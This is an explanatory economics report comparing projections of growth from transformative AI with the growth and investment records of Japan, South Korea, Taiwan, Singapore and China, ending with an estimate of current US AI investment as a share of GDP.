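# Economic growth from transformative AI, and the investment it would take, compared with history's fastest-growing economies

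## What is being compared: growth rates, investment rates and the projections for AI

Economic growth is the increase in the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. The United States currently grows by about 2 percent a year. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, for instance by doing most human work. Some economists and AI developers project that it could raise growth to 10, 15 or even 30 percent a year. An economy growing that fast would need far more machinery, buildings and power supply, and it would have to pay for them out of what it produces. A growth projection therefore implies a level of investment, though usually without stating it. Comparing that level with the record of fast-growing countries requires a few terms from growth economics.

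### A small economy in numbers

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. If a country's GDP is $100 billion and prices rise by 3 percent, the next year's GDP will be $103 billion even though production hasn't changed. Real GDP leaves out the price change, and the growth rate is the yearly percentage change in real GDP.

The economy spends $25 billion of its $100 billion GDP on new buildings, machines, software and similar assets. National accountants call this spending gross fixed capital formation, and its share of GDP is the investment rate, here 25 percent. The capital stock, the value of all produced assets in use, is $300 billion. That is three times a year's output, so the capital-output ratio is 3. At a depreciation rate of 5 percent, $15 billion of capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, and $15 billion of the investment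 replaces it. The remaining $10 billion increases the capital stock by 3.3 percent.

How much more does the economy then produce? That depends on how much capital matters in production, and economists usually gauge this from incomes. Suppose that owners of capital receive $35 billion in profits, rent and interest, while workers receive $65 billion. The capital share is then 35 percent and the labor share 65 percent. In competitive markets, 1 percent more capital raises output by roughly 0.35 percent, and 1 percent more labor raises it by 0.65 percent. With a workforce growing by 0.7 percent a year, the two inputs together account for about 1.6 percentage points of growth. If output in fact grows by 2.5 percent, 0.9 points remain, and this remainder is the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital:

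growth of output = TFP growth + (capital share × growth of capital) + (labor share × growth of labor)

2.5 ≈ 0.9 + (0.35 × 3.3) + (0.65 × 0.7)

Better technology and better organization both raise TFP. These values are typical of the United States, except for the capital-output ratio, which is a round number chosen for the example. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, used the same capital share, depreciation rate, workforce growth and initial TFP growth, with an investment rate between 20 and 30 percent.

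The investment rate is the share of this year's output that is invested, while the growth rate is the percentage change in output from last year. If the small economy raised its investment from $25 billion to $40 billion, the net addition to capital would be $25 billion and the capital stock would grow by 8.3 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, output would grow by about 4.3 percent. Raising the investment rate by 15 points would therefore add less than two points to growth. That gain would shrink because capital would be growing faster than output, so depreciation would equal a larger share of output each year. Capital growth would fall to 7.8 percent in the second year.

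### From growth rates to levels

Growth compounds, so small differences in the annual rate become very large over time. An economy that grows at a rate g for n years ends up (1 + g)ⁿ times as large as it began. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would multiply output by ten in the same period, and by a hundred in 30 years.

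| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

Each growth rate in the table is constant from the first year. As Moll and Imas point out, growth would more likely rise gradually, and after a slow start the later years have to be faster. An economy that grows 2 percent a year for five years must then grow about 6.1 percent a year for the next ten to double within 15 years.

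### The range of published projections

Published figures for AI and growth run from a few hundredths of a percentage point a year to 30 percent a year or more. They include forecasts, scenarios and model outputs. A forecast is what somebody expects to happen. A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held, whether or not its author thinks them likely. A model output is the number that a set of equations yields for chosen inputs, and the modeler may not believe it. For example, the GATE model yields growth of 30 percent, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not predict such a rate for the United States over the next ten years.

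Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collected fourteen studies published between March 2023 and September 2025. The smallest estimate came from MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect (20 percent), the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years (23 percent), the average cost saving (27 percent) and the labor share in the affected work (53.5 percent), which gives close to 0.7 percent.

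Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own readings of the evidence and got a gain ten times as large, 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI affects 60 percent of tasks, that half of these are worth automating and that the saving is 40 percent. None of these inputs is more than three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them together. Acemoglu's lower inputs come from studies from 2023 and 2024, when AI systems could do much less than they can now. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for three scenarios to 2030. Only the "extreme" scenario reaches double-digit growth.

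Most of the estimates by banks, consultancies and international organizations in Cunningham's collection lie between Acemoglu's figure and about 1.5 percentage points a year. All the estimates below are model outputs, and they are additions to the growth that would have occurred without AI.

| Institution and date | Place and period | Addition per year |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | United States, ten years following widespread adoption | 1.5 points of labor productivity growth |
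| OECD, December 2024 | United States, ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth |
| European Central Bank, March 2025 | Euro area, ten years | 0.3 points of TFP growth |
| International Monetary Fund, April 2025 | Europe, five years | 0.2 points of productivity growth |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025 | United States, to 2035 | 0.15 points of productivity and GDP growth |

McKinsey's June 2023 estimate, between 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, is in the same range. Even the Goldman Sachs figure would raise the growth rate of an economy growing at 2 percent only to about 3.5 percent. Several of these studies leave out some of the ways AI might raise growth. The Goldman Sachs estimate excludes robotics and outdoor or physical work, and the Penn Wharton estimate excludes new products and quality improvements.

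Cunningham's summary column mixes different kinds of quantities. The entry for the Bank for International Settlements is 2.5 percent, but its economists assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth and then calculated the effect on output. The 18 percent entry for Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh is listed as excess growth, although it is the total growth rate in a scenario where AI takes over all human work within 20 years.

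Sytsma's RAND study falls between the institutional estimates and the very high figures. It compares two scenarios for 2025 to 2045, calibrated largely to US data. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI systems work and do research on their own, and their number rises with the stock of computing equipment. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Growth averaged 2.0 percent a year in Tool World and 5.8 percent in Agent World, against 1.8 percent without AI. The Agent World median was 4.6 percent, because a minority of very fast runs pulls up the mean. Those runs raise the average size of the economy even more. The study's average ratio of the Agent World economy to the Tool World one is 3.55, whereas compounding the two average growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of about 2.1.

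Sytsma presents the scenarios as boundaries for thinking about policy, not as predictions. Agent World assumes that developers learn to make such systems safe. The gap between the worlds depended most on how many AI workers a unit of computing equipment can support and what share of GDP goes into that equipment. Sytsma varied the share from 0.3 to 10 percent and called the upper end speculative.

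The highest figures come mostly from people in or near the AI industry. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year, according to Moll and Imas. In an essay the month before, he treated sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent as plausible once AI speeds up science, according to *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*. Neither report gives a date by which growth would reach those rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in June 2024, writing in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, that we could see "economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". His claim is about the 2030s and depends on AI far more capable than any human, which then solves robotics and automates physical work too. He allows that regulation and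 public resistance might delay this.

Growth of 30 percent a year is also the usual threshold for "explosive growth". In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined the term as growth of more than 30 percent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and asked whether it would occur by 2100. So a single country could pass 30 percent without meeting that definition.

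### What forecasters expect

The best source of forecasts in the strict sense is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5 percent a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run.

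The respondents also considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist expected growth of 3.5 percent if it happened. The economists' 80 percent interval for growth in 2050 under this scenario ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent, and even the top of that interval is below Amodei's range. Some economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

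Cunningham attributed the disagreement over growth mainly to different expectations about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating disagreement in their data about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and found that the second accounted for most of the total. That makes the economics of the projections, including investment, harder to ignore. Two people may agree that AI will soon outperform humans at most work and still forecast growth rates that differ by a factor of five or more.

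In September 2026 Elon Musk guessed that AI would raise US GDP growth from about 2 percent to about 4 percent in 2027, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4% in 2027* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027 was 2.4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth still appeared small.

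### The bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 five people bet money on how fast US real GDP per person will grow. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the last quarter of 2033, this figure is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest value in any quarter at least one year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession would not count. The bet uses the official series of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and counts only humans as persons, even if statisticians one day include AI systems in the population.

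The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, for a total of $60,000. Moll staked $40,000 against them and Andrew Ho staked $200,000, for a total of $240,000. All the stakes are indexed to consumer prices. At these four-to-one odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. That figure follows from the odds they agreed on and isn't necessarily either side's forecast. Presumably the fast-growth side thinks the chance is higher, and Moll and Ho think it is lower.

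The bet depends on a single year of very fast growth. If output per person rose by 12 percent every year until the end of 2033, the fast-growth side would lose, even though growth would have been within Amodei's range. An older wager, also at four-to-one odds, has a higher threshold and a later deadline. Under the terms reproduced in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043.

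## The historical yardstick: what fast-growing countries invested and how fast they grew

The usual yardstick for very fast growth is a group of East Asian economies. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China each grew by about 9 to 10 percent a year for fifteen years or more while investing heavily. The table compares their fast decades with the United States today. Its last column divides the average investment rate by the growth rate, which gives the percentage of GDP invested for each percentage point of growth.

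| Economy and period | Average investment rate | Highest year in the period | Growth per year | Investment per point of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1955–70 | 27.2% | 38.6% (1970) | 10.2% | 2.7 |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 28.4% | 37.3% (1990) | 8.9% | 3.2 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 29.8% | 40.3% (1974) | 9.0% | 3.3 |
| China, 1978–2014 | 34.0% | 44.5% (2013) | 9.7% | 3.5 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 34.4% | 46.2% (1984) | 8.9% | 3.9 |
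| United States, latest year | 21.8% | – | about 2% | about 11 |

The investment rates for South Korea, Singapore and China are the World Bank's annual figures for gross fixed capital formation, taken from IndexMundi's *Korea*, *Singapore* and *China*. Those for Japan and Taiwan come from the Penn World Table, an academic database, through FRED's *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Japan* and its matching series for Taiwan. The figures for Japan and Taiwan, and the American figure from Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*, include inventories.

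Japan's growth rate comes from Kosai and Ogino's *High Economic Growth, 1955–70*, and China's comes from MERICS's *Is excessive domestic investment hurting China* (2020). The rates for the other three economies come from Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994), which reports logarithmic growth rates. The table converts these to ordinary percentage rates, which are slightly higher. For example, a logarithmic rate of 8.5 percent equals an ordinary rate of 8.9 percent.

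The East Asian economies invested between 2.7 and 3.9 percent of GDP for each percentage point of growth, compared with about 11 percent in the United States. Most investment in a slow-growing economy only replaces worn-out capital, as in the small economy of the previous section, so the ratio of investment to growth becomes very large as growth approaches zero. The higher American ratio therefore doesn't mean that American investment is a quarter as productive. Each ratio describes one country in one period and doesn't show how much investment another point of growth would require.

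### Common errors in comparing the figures

Published investment rates for a single country can differ by more than the rates of the countries in the table differ from one another. A small part of this is due to whether the rate includes inventories. The World Bank's *Gross capital formation (% of GDP)* defines gross capital formation as spending on fixed assets plus the change in inventories. China's gross capital formation peaked at 46.6 percent of GDP in 2011, according to CEIC's *China Investment*, while its fixed investment peaked at 44.5 percent in 2013.

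The choice of prices matters far more. The Penn World Table values investment and output at purchasing power parities, a common set of prices for all countries, whereas the World Bank series uses each country's own prices. Singapore's investment rate in 1960 is 46 percent in FRED's Penn World Table series and 9.5 percent in the World Bank's. South Korea's in 1996 is 50 percent in FRED's series from an older edition of the Penn World Table and 37.5 percent in the World Bank's. A writer could therefore cite a respectable source for Korea having once invested half its GDP, or for its never having reached 40 percent. The difference is smaller over the periods in the table. On the Penn World Table's basis, Korea's average rises to 31.3 percent and China's to 35.8 percent, and their investment per point of growth becomes 3.5 and 3.7.

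Another error is to quote peak years as typical. Fast-growing countries invested 27 to 34 percent of GDP on average over the whole period, and only Singapore, China and Taiwan reached 40 percent or more, in their highest years. Japan invested only 17 percent in 1955, at the start of its fastest growth, and China's fixed investment did not pass 40 percent until 2009, after three decades of rapid growth.

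Growth rates have a similar problem. Taiwan's population grew by almost 2 percent a year, so its 9.0 percent growth in total output was about 7 percent per person. The August 2026 bet sets a threshold of 15 percent growth in output per person, so the comparable figure for Taiwan is about 7 percent.

Some of the highest growth rates in the literature cover only part of an economy. In Young's figures, South Korea's economy outside agriculture grew by more than 15 percent a year between 1966 and 1970, but the number of workers in it also rose by about 10 percent a year because people were leaving farms so quickly.

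### How much came from capital, labor and productivity

Investment produced only part of this growth, so the table is not a fair guide to what investment can do. Economists have argued since the early 1990s over how large that part was.

Young used a finer version of the previous section's equation, dividing capital into five types, including machinery and residential buildings, and weighting workers by their hours, age, sex and education. In Singapore, for example, output grew by 8.5 percent a year between 1966 and 1990 in logarithmic terms. Capital grew by 11.5 percent a year and received 53 percent of income, so it contributed 6.1 percentage points of growth. Labor grew by 5.7 percent a year and received the other 47 percent, so it contributed 2.7 points. Together the inputs contributed 8.8 points, slightly more than output growth, so TFP fell by 0.3 percent a year.

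The published version, Young (1995), *The tyranny of numbers*, revised some of the estimates. *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023) collected its results, which cover roughly 1966 to 1990. The rows for South Korea and Taiwan leave out agriculture, so their growth rates are higher than in the first table.

| Economy | Growth per year | From capital | From labor | From TFP |
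|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Singapore | 8.7 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Hong Kong | 7.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Capital accounts for almost two-thirds of Singapore's growth, but labor contributed more than capital did in South Korea and Taiwan. Many summaries of this work nevertheless conclude that East Asia as a whole grew by accumulating capital. The share of Singapore's population at work rose from 27 to 51 percent in 24 years, and South Korea's from 27 to 36 percent. The share of Korean workers with at least some secondary education rose from about a quarter to three-quarters. A country can make such changes only once, and rich countries have already made most of them. Hong Kong is an exception among the four because it grew by more than 7 percent a year while its investment rate hardly changed.

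Japan's growth had even more varied sources. Edward Denison and William Chung of the Brookings Institution studied the years 1953 to 1971, when national income grew by 8.77 percent a year. According to Econlib's summary of their findings, capital contributed 2.10 percentage points (about a quarter of the total), new knowledge 1.97, economies of scale 1.94 and labor 1.85. Most of the rest came from people leaving inefficient farms for other work.

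### Krugman's reading and the replies

Paul Krugman popularized the argument in a 1994 article, *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*. He compared the four economies with the Soviet Union of the 1950s and 1960s, which had also grown quickly by adding inputs. He argued that such growth owed more to perspiration than to inspiration, and would fade as each addition of capital yielded less. A 1994 study by Jong-Il Kim and Lawrence Lau used a different statistical method and found no productivity growth in any of the four. According to Felipe and McCombie, Singapore's government responded to the debate by setting a target of 2 percent TFP growth a year.

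Krugman had doubted the Singapore result two years earlier. Singapore's factories processed so many foreign components that its imports exceeded its GDP, so a small error in valuing those components would cause a large error in measured output. Taiwan's figures have a different weakness, because its statisticians assume that government employees become more productive every year, an assumption most countries' statisticians don't make. When Young replaced it with the standard assumption, Taiwan's TFP growth outside agriculture fell from 2.4 to 1.9 percent a year. Errors of half a percentage point are large relative to TFP growth of 2 percent, though they matter little to a growth rate of 9 percent.

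Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, found that East Asia's productivity growth was moderate compared with that of developed countries, but high and sustained compared with that of other developing regions.

Richard Nelson and Howard Pack objected to the weights used in growth accounting. Capital per worker rose greatly in these economies, but capital's share of income hardly changed. If machines cannot easily replace workers, adding many more machines should lower the return on each one enough to reduce capital's share. Labor-saving technology may have prevented that fall. In that case, multiplying capital growth by the observed share attributes to capital some growth that came from technology. Correcting for this would raise estimated TFP growth, but the size of the correction depends on how easily machines can replace workers, which is hard to measure. Nelson and Pack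 also stressed the effort it took for firms to learn to use foreign equipment well, which growth accounting does not record separately.

Growth accounting also does not show what caused the growth. Firms buy machines because they expect to use them profitably, and better technology makes more purchases profitable. Even if the method attributes three-quarters of a country's growth to capital, the country would not necessarily have grown three-quarters as fast without new technology. Felipe and McCombie point out that it would have had much less reason to invest. They would give up growth accounting altogether, because output is by definition the sum of wages and profits, and the method therefore yields a TFP figure whether or not the economy works as the theory assumes.

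Krugman's forecast was half right. Growth in the four economies did slow, but none ended up like the Soviet Union. The dispute over what caused their growth does not change the investment figures. Whether new machines caused the growth or followed from better technology, these economies had to build them, and they spent about 30 percent of GDP a year doing so.

### China compared with its neighbors

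China's record looks at first like the opposite of Singapore's. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) attributes 80 percent of China's growth in output per person between 1978 and 2023 to TFP. But output per person grew by 7.7 percent a year and TFP by only 3.05 percent, so the 80 percent figure needs explaining.

Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues credit capital with contributing to growth only when it grows faster than output. They attribute capital growth that merely keeps pace with output to higher productivity, reasoning that better technology attracts investment. For China, they therefore credit capital only with the 1.3 percent annual rise in the capital-output ratio. Young's method counts all capital growth, and applying it to the same Chinese figures attributes 40 percent of the growth to TFP and 58 percent to capital. Fernández-Villaverde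 and colleagues also count workers without adjusting for education, so their TFP figure includes the gains from better schooling. Some of the contrast between China and its neighbors is real, since China's 3.05 percent exceeds every TFP growth rate in the second table, but much of it comes from these differences in method.

They also compare the countries at the same stage of development. Japan's output per person in 1950 was $3,138 in 2021 dollars, adjusted for purchasing power. Taiwan reached that level in 1961, South Korea in 1972 and China in 1995. Almost thirty years after those dates, Japan, Taiwan and China had nearly the same output per person, and South Korea's was somewhat higher. China had invested a larger share of its GDP than the others, and its capital earned a lower return.

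The paper's "neoclassical" model is a standard one in which households choose how much to save and invest, and a poor country's technology gradually approaches the American level. It reproduces China's growth well, and also China's investment up to 2008. This shows that ordinary economic theory predicts very high investment when productivity rises as it did in China. The model does not explain why productivity rose, because its path of total factor productivity (TFP) is taken from the data.

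### Diminishing returns

If the number of workers and the technology stay the same, each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. A second excavator helps a road crew less than the first, and there may be nobody to drive a tenth. Singapore's experience over decades shows how the investment needed for the same amount of growth can rise.

| Singapore | Average investment rate | Growth per year | Investment per point of growth | TFP growth |
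|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 24% | 13.3% | 1.8 | 3.9% |
| 1970–80 | 36% | 8.9% | 4.0 | −1.6% |
| 1980–90 | 38% | 7.0% | 5.4 | −0.7% |

Singapore's growth rate fell by almost half even though it raised its investment rate by more than half. The falling TFP figures suggest that it also used its inputs less efficiently after 1970, so diminishing returns were not the only cause.

China's experience is similar on a far larger scale. Its fixed investment stayed between 41 and 45 percent of GDP from 2009 to 2020. Gross capital formation was still 40.6 percent of GDP in 2024, according to CEIC, but growth in the third quarter of 2025 was only 4.8 percent. By these figures, China now invests about 8.5 percent of GDP for each point of growth, compared with an average of 3.5 percent up to 2014.

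Poor use of the money made this worse. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues set China's investment in their model at 44 percent of GDP every year, the model no longer fit China's actual growth after 2009, even though it already allows for diminishing returns. They conclude that a good deal of the investment had low returns, partly because local authorities borrowed to build things for political reasons.

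A comparison in the Lowy Institute's *China's high investment rate* supports the same conclusion. Businesses invested about 15 percent of GDP both in China in 2015–19 and in South Korea in 1976–80, but public investment and housing together came to 30 percent of GDP in China and 13 percent in South Korea.

China may have invested less than its official figures show. Wei Chen and coauthors, whose estimates Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use, put the true investment rate in 2016 about seven percentage points below the official one. That would put it at about 35 percent and make the recent decline in returns look less steep.

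### Investment without growth, and growth without investment

The late Soviet Union is the best-known case of heavy investment that produced little growth. It kept devoting a large part of its output to new factories and equipment through the 1970s and 1980s while its growth slowed. Its planners had few new workers and little new technology to add. The investment rate alone is also a poor guide to growth in today's economies. Iran invests 44 percent of GDP and Algeria 41 percent, according to Factshot. Those rates match or exceed China's, but neither country has grown nearly as fast as the East Asian economies did.

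The most extreme example is China itself during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialization. China's investment rate reached 41 percent in 1959, according to FRED's Penn World Table series. By 1962, output had collapsed to 64 percent of its 1959 level, Felipe and McCombie report.

The growth that followed was mostly recovery. Output rose 77 percent from 1962 to 1966, or about 15 percent a year, which looks like one of the fastest expansions on record, and fixed investment averaged only 20 percent of GDP. But output in 1966 was just 13 percent above its 1959 level, so growth over the full seven years averaged less than 2 percent a year. Fields, factories and skills had survived the collapse, and people only had to put them back into use.

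Japan recovered from the war in much the same way. According to *Japan's Postwar Economy*, national income had fallen below 60 percent of its prewar level by 1946 and was roughly back to that level in 1950, which implies growth of about 14 percent a year. Output per person rose by 7.1 percent a year between 1945 and 1956, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015), but it passed its 1940 level only at the end of that period. This is why the table at the start of this section begins Japan's fast decades in 1955.

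War mobilization can also produce very fast growth for a few years. US real GDP grew by more than 15 percent in each of the years 1941, 1942 and 1943. Workers and factories that had been idle since the Depression went back into production, and the government bought much of what they made. Carmakers stopped building cars for households, and output fell when the war contracts ended. An economy near full employment does not have idle workers and factories on that scale to put back into production.

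Oil discoveries can raise GDP faster still. Guyana's real GDP grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 as new offshore fields came into production. Guyana has fewer than a million people, and in such a small economy one new industry can outweigh everything else. Foreign oil companies paid for most of the equipment. This kind of growth ends when the wells reach full production. Measured output can therefore jump by 15 percent or more in a year, but we can't use such cases to estimate how much a large, fully employed economy would have to invest to keep growing at that pace.

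### Catching up and moving the frontier

The East Asian economies had another advantage that the United States lacks. When they started, far more productive technology than their own already existed elsewhere. A poor country can buy a steel mill whose design foreign engineers have spent decades improving, and its output per worker rises as soon as people learn to run the plant. This is called catch-up growth. At the technological frontier, somebody has to invent a better design before anyone can buy it.

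In the figures that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues use, total factor productivity grew by 3.05 percent a year in China and 0.68 percent in the United States between 1978 and 2023. China's output per person rose from 2.6 percent of the American level to 30 percent over the same period.

Catch-up growth slows as the gap closes, often well before a country draws level. Japan's output per person was 69 percent of the American level when its rapid growth ended in 1973, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate that Japan's total factor productivity (TFP) has stopped converging at 55 percent of the American level and South Korea's at slightly below two-thirds, while Taiwan's has reached 81 percent. If China follows its neighbors and its TFP levels off at 45 percent of the American level, they project that the American economy will be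 growing faster than the Chinese one by 2034. If China's TFP instead approached 70 percent, that would not happen until 2055.

The historical record makes growth of 15 percent in the United States look harder to achieve, because the East Asian economies could borrow technology and draw on large reserves of labor, yet still averaged no more than about 10 percent. But none of them had a technology that could do the work of people or invent new technology itself, so their growth rates don't set an upper limit for an economy in which AI does both.

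Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues touch on this possibility for China. The United Nations expects China's population eventually to shrink by 1.7 percent a year. At that rate, total output could grow by 3 percent a year only if TFP grew by 4.7 percent, which they call a very high bar for a country at China's level of income. They think advances in AI and automation make such TFP growth conceivable, but they find little historical evidence that any country could sustain it for long.

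## Measuring AI investment on the same basis

The United States invests about 22 percent of its GDP, while the East Asian economies averaged 27 to 34 percent in their decades of fast growth. To see how far AI could close that gap, we need AI investment as a share of US GDP. News reports usually give the capital spending of a few technology companies, meaning what they pay for buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets. A national investment rate covers all investment within a country in one year, so the companies' totals need several corrections, partly because they leave out other investors and include what the companies build abroad.

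### What the largest builders spend

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the building. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up their capital spending and uses the total as the starting point for a model of growth.

| Year | Capital spending of the five firms | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
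|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The 2026 total comes mostly from forecasts that the companies gave their investors. None of the companies had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated each firm's spending from its contracts, leases and plans. Their 2027 estimate for Amazon, $285 billion, is based partly on the computing capacity Amazon has promised to OpenAI and Anthropic.

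Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have since raised their 2026 forecasts, while Microsoft has cut its own slightly. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that at the end of October, Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same figures for Amazon and Microsoft. The four forecasts total $720–740 billion, compared with $690 billion in Wachter and Wachter's forecast. Adding the $55.7 billion Oracle spent in its latest financial year, which ended in May, brings the total for the five to about $785 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*). Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms without Oracle are likely to spend a trillion dollars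 that year.

US GDP is also larger than the $31.5 trillion Wachter and Wachter projected for 2026. Figures in Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) imply about $33.6 trillion. The two updates nearly cancel out, and the five firms' spending comes to 2.3 percent of GDP.

### From company totals to American investment

These companies build data centers worldwide, so dividing their total spending by US GDP overstates their US investment as a share of GDP. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI trends, assumes that about 70 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending takes place in the United States. The true share could be lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) cites estimates that the country has only about half of the world's data center capacity, though that figure includes older data centers and those of Chinese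 companies.

Some of the spending has little to do with AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses and delivery equipment for its retail business. Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which its cloud division accounted for $51 billion, and part of that pays for ordinary web hosting and data storage. Subtracting what the five firms spent in 2022, before the boom, roughly removes the spending unrelated to AI. The resulting estimate is too high if their other spending has grown since then, and too low if they were already spending on AI in 2022.

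| Step, for 2026 | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capital spending of the five firms | $785 billion | 2.3% |
| The 70 percent spent in the United States | $550 billion | 1.6% |
| After subtracting 70 percent of 2022 spending | $441 billion | 1.3% |

This last figure leaves out some AI investment by other firms. When a technology company rents a data center, the cost of building it may never appear in that company's capital spending. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will rent them once they are finished. Other investors are paying the remaining $33 billion. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that company figures could increasingly understate AI investment as leasing spreads. The figure also leaves out smaller builders.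 Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's xAI and four companies that rent out AI computing power, including CoreWeave, spent $38 billion in 2025, or about 0.1 percent of GDP.

Adding such items carelessly would count some assets twice. Microsoft already includes certain long leases in its capital spending, so adding the developer's cost for the same building would count it again. Adding Nvidia's chip sales would also double count, because the buyers have recorded the chips as their own investment. So would adding the computing contracts of OpenAI and Anthropic, which help pay for data centers that Amazon, Microsoft and others own.

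Counting multi-year commitments as one year's investment causes even larger errors. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to Fitzgerald. That is more than four times its capital spending for the year. But the payments will be spread over several years, and some are for energy, which is not investment.

### What the national statistics show

National accounts avoid most of these problems because they record investment in the country where it takes place, whoever pays for it. But they have no separate line for AI. Soto and colleagues recommend using several series together. The Census Bureau publishes monthly spending on data center construction, but this excludes the equipment inside, which makes up most of the value. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes investment in computers, including ordinary office machines.

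Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, added data center construction to investment in computers and communications equipment and got a total of about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. To separate the AI boom from normal spending, he extended the 2015 to 2022 trend and counted only the spending above it. This excess was 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026 and was on track to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

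Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives 1.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. Epoch's figure is slightly higher than Furman's, even though it covers an earlier quarter, because Epoch subtracts the pre-boom trend only from spending on computers and counts all data-center construction and networking equipment.

Furman's 1.3 percent matches the corrected company figure above. The match is partly luck, since the company figure omits leased data centers and smaller builders, but it suggests that the corrections are about the right size. AI investment in the United States is therefore probably about 1.5 percent of GDP. It is certainly no more than 2.5 percent, a figure that includes every office computer and telephone network.

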